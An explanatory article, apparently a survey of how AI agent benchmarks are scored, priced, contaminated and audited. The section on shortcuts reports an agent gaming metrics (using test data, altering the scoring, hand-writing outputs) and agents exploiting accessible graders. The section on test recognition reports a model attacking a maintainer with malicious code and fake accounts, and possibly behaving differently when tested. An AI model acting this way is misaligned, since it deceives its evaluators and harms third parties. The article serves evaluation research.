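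To get a *confidence interval*, a range that reflects this uncertainty, Li and colleagues use a task-cluster bootstrap. A program draws 507 tasks at random from the 507, allowing repeats, and keeps all 20 results for each task it draws. It calculates the score, repeats this many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. For Opus 5 this range is 62.8% to 70.2%, four times as wide as the range from the naive calculation. For GPT-5.4 it is 62.2% to 68.5%. The order of these two models on pass@1 is therefore uncertain, though Opus 5's lead on pass^20 is far too large to be explained by the choice of tasks.

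A benchmark with 100 tasks is much less precise. Each of ThinkingBox's five kinds of business has about that many, and the leading models' standard errors there are mostly between 3 and 5 points, so their 95% intervals extend roughly 6 to 10 points either way. On the insurance tasks, Opus 5 scored 65.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 65.3% and GPT-5.4 62.7%, differences too small to show which is best. On the hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 68.1% and Opus 5 scored 50.0%, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. If two agents' results varied across tasks as much as Opus 5's do, a benchmark would need about 3,500 tasks to establish a two-point gap by comparing their averages. ShellBench's top three models are 1.1 points apart on 100 tasks, and Koc and colleagues publish no confidence intervals for the differences.

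Testers can do better by comparing two agents task by task, since both usually attempt the same tasks. They can then ignore the tasks that both agents pass or both fail. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test with customer-management software, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed five more of the 555 tasks than Claude Opus 5. Suppose their results differed on 45 tasks, with Gemini passing 25 and Claude passing the other 20. If a fair coin were tossed 45 times, the numbers of heads and tails would differ by at least five more than half the time, so Gemini's lead could easily be due to chance.

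CRM-Agent-Bench ran two more rounds to check the agents' ranking. Such reruns can show whether a lead persists on the same tasks, but not whether it would hold on new ones. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, the standard deviation of each agent's score across three rounds was between 0.6 and 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last each time, while some agents next to each other in the middle of the ranking swapped places.

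### What the harness changes

None of these intervals accounts for the harness, which can change a score more than the choice of tasks does. The clearest example comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), the project that ran GAIA under common conditions. One of its nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench, requires an agent to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The HAL team reported in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own harness and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. After the team corrected grading errors, the Claude Code score rose to 95%.

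An older model, Opus 4.1, did better in the team's harness, scoring 51% compared with 42% in Claude Code. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a single run for each of these results. The gap between harnesses is four of the 45 tasks for Opus 4.1, which could easily be chance, and 16 for Opus 4.5. The HAL team doesn't know the cause, but suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to Claude Code, or that detailed instructions that helped weaker models hinder stronger ones.

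ShellBench compares harnesses more systematically. These are the pass@1 scores of its top three models:

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |

Astra beats Fable by 4.3 points in Pi and loses to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. Over the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the gap between the best and worst model in one harness was typically 47.9 points, while the gap between the best and worst harness for one model was typically 8.3. Among the top five models, the same gaps were 7.9 and 9.6 points. Someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one should therefore look at the model first, but someone choosing among the leaders has as much reason to test harnesses.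 (Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, whose average was third of the five.)

The harness matters less when a task needs no tools. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 a set of short programming problems, both through ThinkingBox's harness and directly. The two scores differed by 0.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.2 points for GPT-5.2.

### Step limits and reasoning budgets

A harness's limits can also affect a score, though ThinkingBox's limit of ten follow-up messages rarely did. Only 227 of the 15,000 conversations in Li and colleagues' sample reached the tenth message, so the limit can have affected at most 1.5% of them. With a limit of two or three messages, GLM-5.1 would probably lose many more passes than GPT-5.4, because over 1,000 conversations each, the user sent 2,762 follow-up messages to GLM-5.1 and 512 to GPT-5.4. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer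 infrastructure, describes a much longer attempt, which ran for 1,630 steps. Any ordinary limit would have ended it early and saved a good deal of money.

Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before they act. In 2025, HAL compared lower and higher settings and found that more reasoning brought no gain or lowered the score in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. In ShellBench, by contrast, 18 of 19 models from late 2026 scored higher at the highest setting than at the lowest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% to 48.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra from 50.5% to 66.4%. ShellBench's result is based on more data, about 1,500 attempts for each model at each setting, and is a better guide to current models.

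The exception was Gemini 4 Carbon, which fell from 60.4% to 56.3%. Most of the drop came from the Pi harness, where it fell from 61.3% to 46.0%, while in Codex it rose by three points. The drop was therefore more likely caused by a fault in how Gemini and Pi work together than by too much thinking.

The reasoning setting can change which model ranks first. Fable 5.2 led ShellBench at the lowest setting and GPT-6.2 Astra led at the highest, though "high" doesn't mean the same amount of reasoning for every model.

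### Cost per attempt and cost per dependable task

Li and colleagues estimated what each model's 10,140 attempts would cost at list prices. They divided the total by the number of successful attempts, and also by the number of tasks that the model passed all 20 times:

| Model | Total | Per attempt | Per success | Per task passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $800 | $0.079 | $0.127 | $9.76 |
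| GPT-5.4 | $870 | $0.086 | $0.131 | $6.80 |
| Kimi-K3 | $1,406 | $0.139 | $0.242 | $20.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,721 | $0.170 | $0.291 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3,206 | $0.316 | $0.475 | $13.30 |

Kimi-K3 costs less than GPT-6 Astra per attempt and per success, but nearly three times as much per dependable task. The figures in the last column divide the cost of 20 attempts at all 507 tasks by the small number of tasks the model got right every time. They are useful only for comparing models tested in the same way, not for estimating what a customer would pay for one job.

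These estimates leave out the damage that failures do. If an attempt costs *a*, succeeds with probability *p*, and costs *h* to put right when it fails, then the cost per success is

(*a* + (1 − *p*)*h*) / *p*

With *h* = 0, GPT-5.6 Sol is the cheapest of the five. If the measured pass rates are accurate, GPT-5.4 becomes cheaper once a failure costs about five cents, which is less than most companies would have to spend to correct a wrong refund. At $5 per failure, the cost per success is $3.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.78 for GPT-5.4, and the price of the model hardly matters.

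Spending more doesn't reliably improve results either. Running the same 12 tasks in *InfraBench* cost between $0.82 and $193.93, depending on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash cost the most, largely because it kept calling tools and rereading the results, but it scored below the leading Claude models. In HAL, the most expensive model was among the best choices for its price on only one of nine benchmarks. On ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of attempts at an estimated $0.19 each, and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% at $1.10. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% between its release and HAL's report.

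### When to use which measure

pass@k is the right measure when failed attempts do no harm and someone can recognise a success. A programmer with a good set of tests can let an agent try ten times and keep the version that passes. It is also useful before training, because a model can learn from its own successes only on tasks that it sometimes solves. Qwen3.8-27B's pass@20 of 89.3% suggested that there was a lot to build on.

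The check has to be accurate, though. If half of all attempts succeed, and the check accepts every good attempt but also one bad attempt in five, then about one in six accepted results is wrong. In the hotel example, the agent can't see the grader's expected records, and a second attempt starts with the booking as the first one left it. Kimi-K3's pass@20 of 93.9% therefore doesn't mean that a hotel could get 94% of requests right by running the model 20 times on each.

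pass^k suits work in which every attempt counts, such as refunds or account access. A hotel doesn't send the same request 20 times, but 20 guests may bring the same kind of problem, and all of them expect the right outcome. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on code for business software, reports pass^5 and omits pass@k on the grounds that its intended users don't want to depend on retries. For a budget or a forecast of how many jobs will succeed, pass@1 is enough.

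None of the three scores measures consistency alone, because an agent that always fails is also consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. The paper also measures how well agents cope with rewordings and broken tools, and whether they can tell when they are likely to be wrong. In its tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, reliability had improved much less than accuracy over about two years. According to Princeton University's *HAL* page, the HAL team has since stopped adding new models to its leaderboard to concentrate on reliability.

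Even 20 passes out of 20 are limited evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds 86% of the time on a task has about a 5% chance of passing it 20 times in a row. A company that handles thousands of similar requests would need a much longer test, or a person to check the agent's work before any money is transferred.

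## Leaked answers, shortcuts and training on the test

More attempts make a score more precise, but they don't help if every attempt benefits from the same flaw. Suppose an agent passes the $1,450 suite task 20 times out of 20. It may have looked up the approval rule and followed it each time, or it may have passed for one of these reasons:

- The model read the task and its solution during training.
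- The agent came across the expected records during the test.
- The agent satisfied the grader without doing the task, as the do-nothing agent did on tau-bench.
- The developers trained the model on many hotel tasks very similar to this one.

The last case is the hardest to judge, since people also learn a job by practising on similar cases.

### Tasks that models saw in training

A language model learns from public text and code, which can include a benchmark's tasks and solutions. Researchers call this *contamination*. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that was long the usual test for coding agents, was especially exposed to it. Each task starts from a real report of a problem in an open-source project on GitHub. The agent gets the report and the project's code, and has to write a change that passes a set of tests. The original programmers' fixes were already on GitHub,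 so a model could have read them in training.

Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI declared in February that the benchmark had lost its value. OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

These two faults are worse together. Suppose a test requires a new function to have a name that the problem report never mentions. A capable agent that has never seen the original fix will probably choose another name and fail, while a model that remembers the fix will use the right name and pass. Once the leading agents have solved all the fair tasks, any further gains may come mostly from remembering fixes.

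Other tests in SWE-bench Verified are too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that agents could pass 5.2% of its tasks without a correct fix, because the tests missed unusual cases. Such weak tests put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard entries in the wrong place. The benchmark is called "Verified" because people checked its tests by hand before it was released.

### MCP-Atlas's public and private halves

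A benchmark's authors can look for contamination by publishing only some of their tasks. Scale AI divided the 1,000 tasks of MCP-Atlas at random into a public and a private half. The public half includes the requests, the tools, the claims that the grader looks for and the reference solutions, so a model that trained on it would have had all the answers. If a model has memorised them, this gap should be large:

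gap = pass rate on the 500 public tasks − pass rate on the 500 private tasks

The gaps for the 20 models ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points, and only Kimi K2.5 did better on the private half. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for the open-weight models.

Bandi and colleagues treat these gaps as a reason for closer checks and not as proof of memorisation. They point out that the comparison covers few models, unevenly spread among companies, and that the result may depend on how the tasks happened to fall into the two halves. A random division doesn't make the halves equally difficult. For a model that passes 70% of tasks, the standard error of the gap is

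√(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 2.9 percentage points

so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. All 20 models also attempted the same two halves. If the public half is slightly easier, nearly every model will do better on it, and 19 positive gaps are then far from 19 separate pieces of evidence.

Every OpenAI model has a gap of at least 7 points, which an easier public half doesn't fully explain. Memorisation doesn't explain it well either, because one of those models, o3 Pro, was released in June 2025, before MCP-Atlas came out. Perhaps the public half happens to contain more tasks that suit OpenAI's models. Scale AI could investigate this by testing more models that are older than the benchmark. Those models can't have trained on the published tasks, so their gaps would be a baseline for newer models from the same company.

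### Answers and graders within the agent's reach

A model that has never seen a task can still find the answer if the tester leaves it within reach. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the agent could access the tests that decide whether a job is done. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could use this to score 100% without completing a single job. Published scores alone don't show whether any agent did this, so someone has to check what the agents did.

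Agents sometimes take such shortcuts without anyone asking them to. In a pilot study for *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent had to improve the best published models on scientific benchmarks, using the original papers, code and data. It produced seriously misleading results in five of the 12 tasks. In some cases it used the test data to choose or tune its model. In others it raised its score without improving the model, for example by changing how the result was calculated, reporting only a favourable part of the data or writing the outputs in by hand.

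Many of the original repositories lacked a clear definition of the measure or a fixed division between training and test data, and an agent told to raise a number can exploit that. Zhong and colleagues don't conclude that the agent set out to cheat, but the resulting score is worthless whether or not it did.

For the main study, Zhong and colleagues cleaned up the benchmarks and kept the test data away from the agent. A second agent ran the submitted models on that data, and a third checked the trajectory for misconduct. The third agent flagged no runs in any of the 25 tasks. It could detect cheating, since auditors built on models from three companies all caught every known case from the pilot.

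The improvement is encouraging, but Zhong and colleagues changed several things at once, and clearer rules may have mattered as much as blocking access to the data. The pilot cases are also a weak test of whether an auditor would catch a new kind of shortcut, because somebody had already noticed them.

### Training on similar tasks

Developers now train agents in simulated environments much like the ones benchmarks use. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts the number of these environments at about a million. Most companies publish little about theirs, so Microsoft's further training of Qwen3.8-27B is a useful public example.

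Microsoft used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. According to the settings that Li and colleagues list, the model worked on 18 tasks at each step and attempted each one eight times. The ThinkingBox grader gave every attempt a reward of 1 or 0. In simplified form, the training then calculates

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of the eight attempts

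If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to act as it did in the successes. If all eight attempts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

Li and colleagues therefore chose 187 training tasks that the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. They left out tasks that it probably passed less than 8% of the time or at least 90% of the time. None of the 187 is among the benchmark's 507 tasks. After 50 steps, or about 7,200 attempts, the share of attempts that passed on the benchmark had risen in all five kinds of business:

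| Tasks | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 64.0% | 67.9% | +3.9 |
| Hotels | 53.4% | 62.7% | +9.3 |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | +8.6 |
| A bank's internal IT desk | 47.9% | 62.4% | +14.5 |
| A consulting firm's IT and HR desk | 45.7% | 54.5% | +8.8 |
| All 507 tasks | 51.7% | 60.8% | +9.1 |

PyTorchKR reports that the number of tasks the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, while the number it passed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446.

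### Better at the work or better at the test?

The model had not trained on any of the 507 tasks, so the gains can't come from memorised answers. It also can't have learned only the habits of one simulated user, because GPT-5 Chat played the users in training and GPT-5.4-mini played them in the benchmark. In the suite task, the model learned to leave the booking unchanged, as a real hotel would want.

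However, the model practised with the same software, the same kind of user and the same strict grader that it later faced in the test. PyTorchKR found that Microsoft calls the benchmark a test outside the range of the training tasks in its blog post, but claims in the code documentation only that the model did better on new tasks from the same kinds of workflow. The claim in the documentation is safer. Microsoft has published 39 example tasks but not the 187 it used, so outsiders can't check how similar those are to the benchmark.

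Some of what the model learned may be conventions specific to the benchmark. For example, an agent can learn from practice that an attempt at the suite task fails without the expected tag, but knowing this helps only at a company that uses the tag. The published scores don't show how much of the gain came from learning such conventions and how much came from better decisions about refunds and approvals.

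Li and colleagues also trained an older model, Qwen3.6-27B, using a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. After 20 steps and at most 1,920 attempts, its pass rate had risen from 32.9% to 53.2%. Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, came out about four months later and scored 51.7% without this training. A short period of practice on similar tasks thus raised the score about as much as moving to the newer model did, and nobody could tell from the scores alone whether a gain came from practice or from a newer model.

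Microsoft interprets Qwen3.8's results as *sharpening*, meaning that the model now does reliably what it could already do occasionally. It compares them with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which Yue, Chen and colleagues found that trained models beat their untrained versions when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the untrained versions solved more problems when each had many. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing abilities easier to use without adding new ones.

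Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) disagree, arguing that this kind of training encourages correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses. If so, on some of the problems that only the untrained model solves, it reached the right answer for the wrong reasons. An agent is less likely to pass by luck in ThinkingBox, where the whole database has to be right, but one that never looks for approvals can still do so.

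ThinkingBox's figures can't settle this dispute. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on a task has a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts, so a net loss of seven tasks out of 507 could easily be due to chance. The 69 additional tasks that the model passed every time are much stronger evidence. For a hotel, sharpening would be an improvement, because a guest gets only one attempt.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model improved at this kind of office work, but not the claim that it became a better agent in general. Microsoft could test the broader claim by running both the original and the trained model on a benchmark with different tools, policies and record-keeping rules, such as tau-bench.

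*DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, also found that training in simulation can carry over to real use. Agents trained to research questions in simulated search environments did as well as agents trained on the live web. The project's small 4-billion-parameter model beat the other open research agents on nine of ten benchmarks. This is good evidence for search, but the result may not extend to agents that change records, because a mistaken refund does lasting damage, unlike a bad search.

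### Models that recognise a test

Even with private tasks and a sound grader, a benchmark can mislead if the model acts differently when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) raises this possibility. In the hacking exercise mentioned earlier, Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario with several models. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested.

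The lower attack rate may mean that the newer models are safer, or that they hold back when they suspect a test. In replays with Mythos 5, the institute told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The attack rate didn't fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt, being told that the target was real should have stopped it, unless it didn't believe what it was told.

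Office benchmarks also give models many clues that they are being tested. In ThinkingBox, the companies are fictional, the date never changes and the customers are unusually patient. A model that suspects a test may look more carefully for the rule the test is designed to make it break, and its score will then overstate how well it treats real customers. It may instead take less care because it assumes the customer isn't real. Testers can search the trajectories for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

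### What testers can do

Private tasks protect against memorisation as long as they stay private. When a tester runs them on a model hosted by its developer, the tasks pass through the developer's computers, so the tester needs an assurance that the developer won't keep them for training. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outside experts could count the mistakes in MMLU only because its questions were public.

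Fresh tasks, written after a model finished training, don't have to be kept secret, but writing them takes work. They may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model had memorised anything. Testers can check the difficulty by running an older model on both sets. Neither private nor fresh tasks show how much a model gained from practising on similar ones. Microsoft's trained model could have gained from such practice even though all 507 benchmark tasks were new to it. To measure that effect, testers need to know what the developers trained on, or use an environment that differs from the usual ones.

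The most direct way to stop an agent from finding answers or changing the tests is to isolate them from it. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping the correct results completely separate from the agent. This should be standard for any benchmark, but it doesn't help when the grader checks too little, as when the do-nothing agent passed tau-bench tasks without needing access to the answers.

Someone therefore also has to read the trajectories, especially from attempts that passed. A model can read all of them and people can check a sample, as in the study by Zhong and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting with odd patterns. If agents keep failing an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

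Public repair depends on outsiders who report faults to a benchmark's maintainers. Microsoft's Wu and Jiang (2026), in *Iteratively improving public benchmarks*, audited DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work on a command line. They found problems in 22 tasks:

| Cause | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the grader | 6 | 4 |
| Ambiguous tasks or tasks that are hard to grade | 5 | 4 |
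| Faults in the environment | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |

Microsoft submitted fixes where nobody else had, and its staff now meet regularly with the maintainers. Fixes are more useful than a list of complaints because they help everyone who runs the repaired benchmark.

However, Wu and Jiang looked for faults in failed runs. This is a good way to find graders that reject valid solutions, but shortcuts and memorised answers show up in runs that pass. Auditing only failures also tends to raise scores, because it fixes the faults that held agents back but not the ones that helped them. Auditors should read a sample of passing runs as carefully, and testers should rerun older models on the repaired tasks before comparing them with new ones.

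## Where agents fail in long tasks, and what current tests miss

Two studies of failed attempts appear to contradict each other on why agents fail. MCP-Atlas (Bandi et al.) attributes 36.7% of failures to tool calls and 63.3% to "cognitive" problems, such as misunderstanding the request or stopping too early. ThinkingBox (Li et al.) attributes 79.9% of failures to tool usage. Developers would therefore work mainly on an agent's reasoning if they relied on MCP-Atlas, but on its tool handling if they relied on ThinkingBox.

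### Two meanings of "tool failure"

The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because five models appear in both studies:

| Model | Tool failures in ThinkingBox | Tool failures in MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.6% | 23.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 88.1% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 28.5% |
| o3 Pro | 67.4% | 57.6% |

Of these five, GPT-5.4 has the largest share of tool failures in ThinkingBox and the smallest in MCP-Atlas, while o3 Pro shows the opposite pattern. This suggests that the two studies count different things as tool failures.

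In MCP-Atlas, a model judge examines every failed attempt. It receives the request, the reference solution, the agent's trajectory and final answer, and the claims that the answer missed. It then picks one main cause from a list of 11. These are the shares for about 6,900 failures by 20 models:

| Group | Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Used no tools | 10.5% |
| | Didn't recover from an error | 10.3% |
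| | Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| | Gave the wrong arguments | 6.9% |
| Cognitive | Stopped too early | 18.7% |
| | Misunderstood the task | 15.1% |
| | Combined results wrongly | 12.0% |
| | Misread a result | 7.6% |
| | Invented a fact | 4.1% |
| | Reasoned wrongly from correct data | 4.1% |
| | Ignored a stated condition | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues use fixed rules instead of a judge. They apply four rules in order, and the first one that fits decides the label. The percentages are averages over 14 models:

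1. *Tool usage* (79.9%): the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup.
2. *No state-changing action* (2.9%): the agent never made a change that the task required.
3. *Incomplete user resolution* (7.0%): the agent ended the conversation without properly dealing with the request.
4. *Wrong state update* (10.3%): the agent made a change, but the final records were wrong.

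The order matters because one attempt can have several faults. In one shop task, a customer complains about a late kitchen mixer. The agent wrongly marks the ticket as solved, then ends the conversation with the fragment "In the meantime?" The last two rules both fit, and the earlier one applies, so the attempt counts as an incomplete resolution. An unrecovered tool error falls under the first rule, so it decides the label whatever else went wrong. ThinkingBox attempts average between one and three tool errors, depending on the model, so the first rule could often apply.

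Another ThinkingBox task shows how the two methods could label the same failure differently. An employee who can only read an admin panel has been promoted and asks for permission to make changes. The agent requests the new permission, and the software returns an error because the employee already has access to the panel. The agent should remove the old permission, grant the new one and record the change in a ticket. Instead, it tells the employee that it has updated his access. Li and colleagues label this a tool usage failure. A judge using MCP-Atlas's list could label it a failure to recover from an error, which counts as a tool failure, or an invented fact, which counts as a cognitive failure.

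MCP-Atlas counts a failed attempt with no tool calls as a tool failure, but the ThinkingBox rules would label it differently because it contains no tool error. Such attempts make up 40.1% of o3 Pro's failures in MCP-Atlas, which probably explains much of o3 Pro's unusual position in the comparison.

The tasks and harnesses differ too. MCP-Atlas grades an answer to a single request, while ThinkingBox requires agents to change records while following a long company policy, so they have more preconditions to miss. MCP-Atlas's harness allows up to five retries per task and gives the model a summary of its tool errors, which should make recovery easier.

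The mix of failure types can vary with the type of work even when the labelling rules stay the same. In ThinkingBox, errors in tool usage account for 84.0% of failures on hotel tasks but 51.3% on car insurance tasks. Wrong state updates, such as granting a payment extension that the policy forbids, account for 29.9% of the insurance failures.

### Where composed tool use breaks

The two studies label failures differently, but in both, most failures don't come from badly written calls. In MCP-Atlas, wrong arguments are the main cause of only 6.9% of failures. Another 48.6% come mainly from how the agent handles its results: it doesn't recover from an error, misreads a result, combines results wrongly or stops before it has everything it needs. ThinkingBox's largest category also concerns how the agent responds to a result, such as an error or an empty search.

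The best-supported conclusion is that when agents use several tools in sequence, they often fail between calls, when they have to interpret one result and decide what to do next. The exact percentages are less reliable. Li and colleagues say their labels identify observable signs of failure rather than unique causes, since an agent may ignore an error and then fail for an unrelated reason. Bandi and colleagues warn that their judge may favour the explanation suggested by the reference solution.

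Fixing one common failure can also expose another. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 232 of MCP-Atlas's 1,000 tasks, and its successor, Opus 4.7, failed 209. The published percentages imply that failures from stopping too early, the most common kind for Opus 4.6, fell from about 84 to about 8, while failures from combining results wrongly rose from about 20 to about 52. An agent that keeps going reaches later steps where it can make other mistakes, so total failures fell by only 23.

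### OSWorld 2.0: workflows that take people hours

Long tasks require an agent to interpret many results, but the typical task in the first OSWorld, the desktop benchmark mentioned earlier, takes a person only about two minutes. That benchmark was hard for models mainly when it was new. At its launch, people completed about 72% of its 369 tasks and the best model completed 12.24%, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of a revised version and the best system 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

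In June 2026, XLANG Lab released a successor to OSWorld with 108 much longer workflows. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) estimates that a skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. One task is to submit a travel expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guide, find receipts in an inbox, match them with bank charges, look up personal details in an earlier claim and fill in an old web portal. While it works, an email arrives that changes the claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent has to ask the user about.

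The email, banking and chat services are local copies, so testers can control what happens in them. The grader checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The strict score counts only tasks that pass every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Epoch AI uses the strict score in its chart of the results.

When OSWorld 2.0 launched, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%, at a cost of about $72 per task. The same model completed 83.5% of the revised first OSWorld. Its two scores on OSWorld 2.0 imply that it earned about 43% of the available credit on tasks it didn't finish, so it did useful work on many tasks that the strict score counts as complete failures.

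Newer models have improved a lot, but their scores are easy to misread. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev lists Astra's 72.6% as a partial score, so it should be compared with the earlier 54.8%, not 20.6%. Steel.dev also lists a strict score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but on modified tasks with modified grading. The best strict score on unmodified tasks and grading appears to be 28.25%, from the agent Simular Sai.

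### What goes wrong over hundreds of steps

*OSWorld 2.0* traces most failures to lost or outdated information, not to an inability to click or write code. In a purchasing task, the agent has to decide which orders to approve and enter them in a workbook. While it reads one of the requests, a chat message replaces an earlier rule. A later correction changes the budget and the list of permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed an approval for one of the purchases.

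These failures resemble the ones in MCP-Atlas and ThinkingBox, because the agent has the tools it needs but doesn't use the latest information correctly.

Agents did little explicit checking and repair. In XLANG Lab's analysis, recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each model's recorded activity. This figure alone doesn't show that agents are bad at repairing mistakes, because an agent that made none would have nothing to repair. But these agents left most tasks unfinished, and in some trajectories, an agent noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

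A final-state grader can't show where such an attempt first went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses model judges to check each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it and 83.4% on OSWorld. Perhaps some attempts reached the right final state without meeting every subgoal, or the judges rejected some valid shortcuts. Either way, the subgoals can help a developer tell an agent that clicks in the wrong place from one that does irrelevant work.

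### Why 99.5% success per call is misleading

The formula *pⁿ* makes OSWorld 2.0's results look like a problem of tiny errors. If an agent completes 20.6% of tasks and each task takes 318 calls, then

*p* = 0.206^(1/318) ≈ 0.995

so the agent would appear to get 99.5% of its calls right. However, the two numbers come from different agents. The average of 318 calls belongs to a run of Claude Opus 4.7 that completed 13.9% of tasks, while the run that completed 20.6% used about 482 calls per task.

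Matching each score with its own number of calls removes that mistake but reveals a larger one. In the table below, "batched" means that the model could make several tool calls in one step:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Calls per task | Implied success per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 481.8 | 99.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single calls | 18.5% | 190.5 | 99.12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single calls | 13.9% | 318.4 | 99.38% |
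| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 149.8 | 98.65% |

When the models make calls one at a time, Opus 4.7 appears more accurate per call than Opus 4.8, even though it completed fewer tasks, because it made more calls. An agent could raise its implied success rate per call by taking unnecessary screenshots. When Opus 4.8 can batch its calls, its implied error rate falls from 0.88% to 0.33%, though it completes only slightly more tasks.

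The calculation also treats every call as equally important. Waiting made up 13.9% of the actions XLANG Lab analysed. A slightly overlong pause rarely ruins an expense claim, but choosing the wrong receipt can, even if the agent enters the amount accurately.

Nor do all tasks have the same chance of success. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* page fits a simple statistical model to 1,835 results:

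*P*(success) = σ(*θ* − *z* + *c*)

Here *θ* is the agent's ability, *z* is the task's difficulty, *c* is apparently an adjustment for the test conditions, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. When one success and one failure were drawn at random from results not used to fit the model, the model gave the success a higher probability about 94% of the time. Success is therefore fairly predictable from the agent, the task and the test conditions. A single error rate per call hides the differences between tasks.

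Task length seems to affect whether agents succeed. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. But longer workflows also tend to involve more documents, more rules and more chances for information to change, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Some short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to length. Of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents. One booking site has a moving pop-up that a person can close without thinking, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be.

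### Agents that score 98% on office tasks

Results from December 2026 look very different. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and had to click and type as a person would. A program then checked the saved files item by item.

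This result is consistent with the low strict scores on OSWorld 2.0. The office test gives partial credit, so an agent can score 98% without completing 98% of tasks perfectly. The models tested were also newer than those in OSWorld 2.0's launch results. Each office task starts with a short brief and the files the agent needs, while many OSWorld 2.0 tasks require the agent to find information in several services and handle changes that occur during the task.

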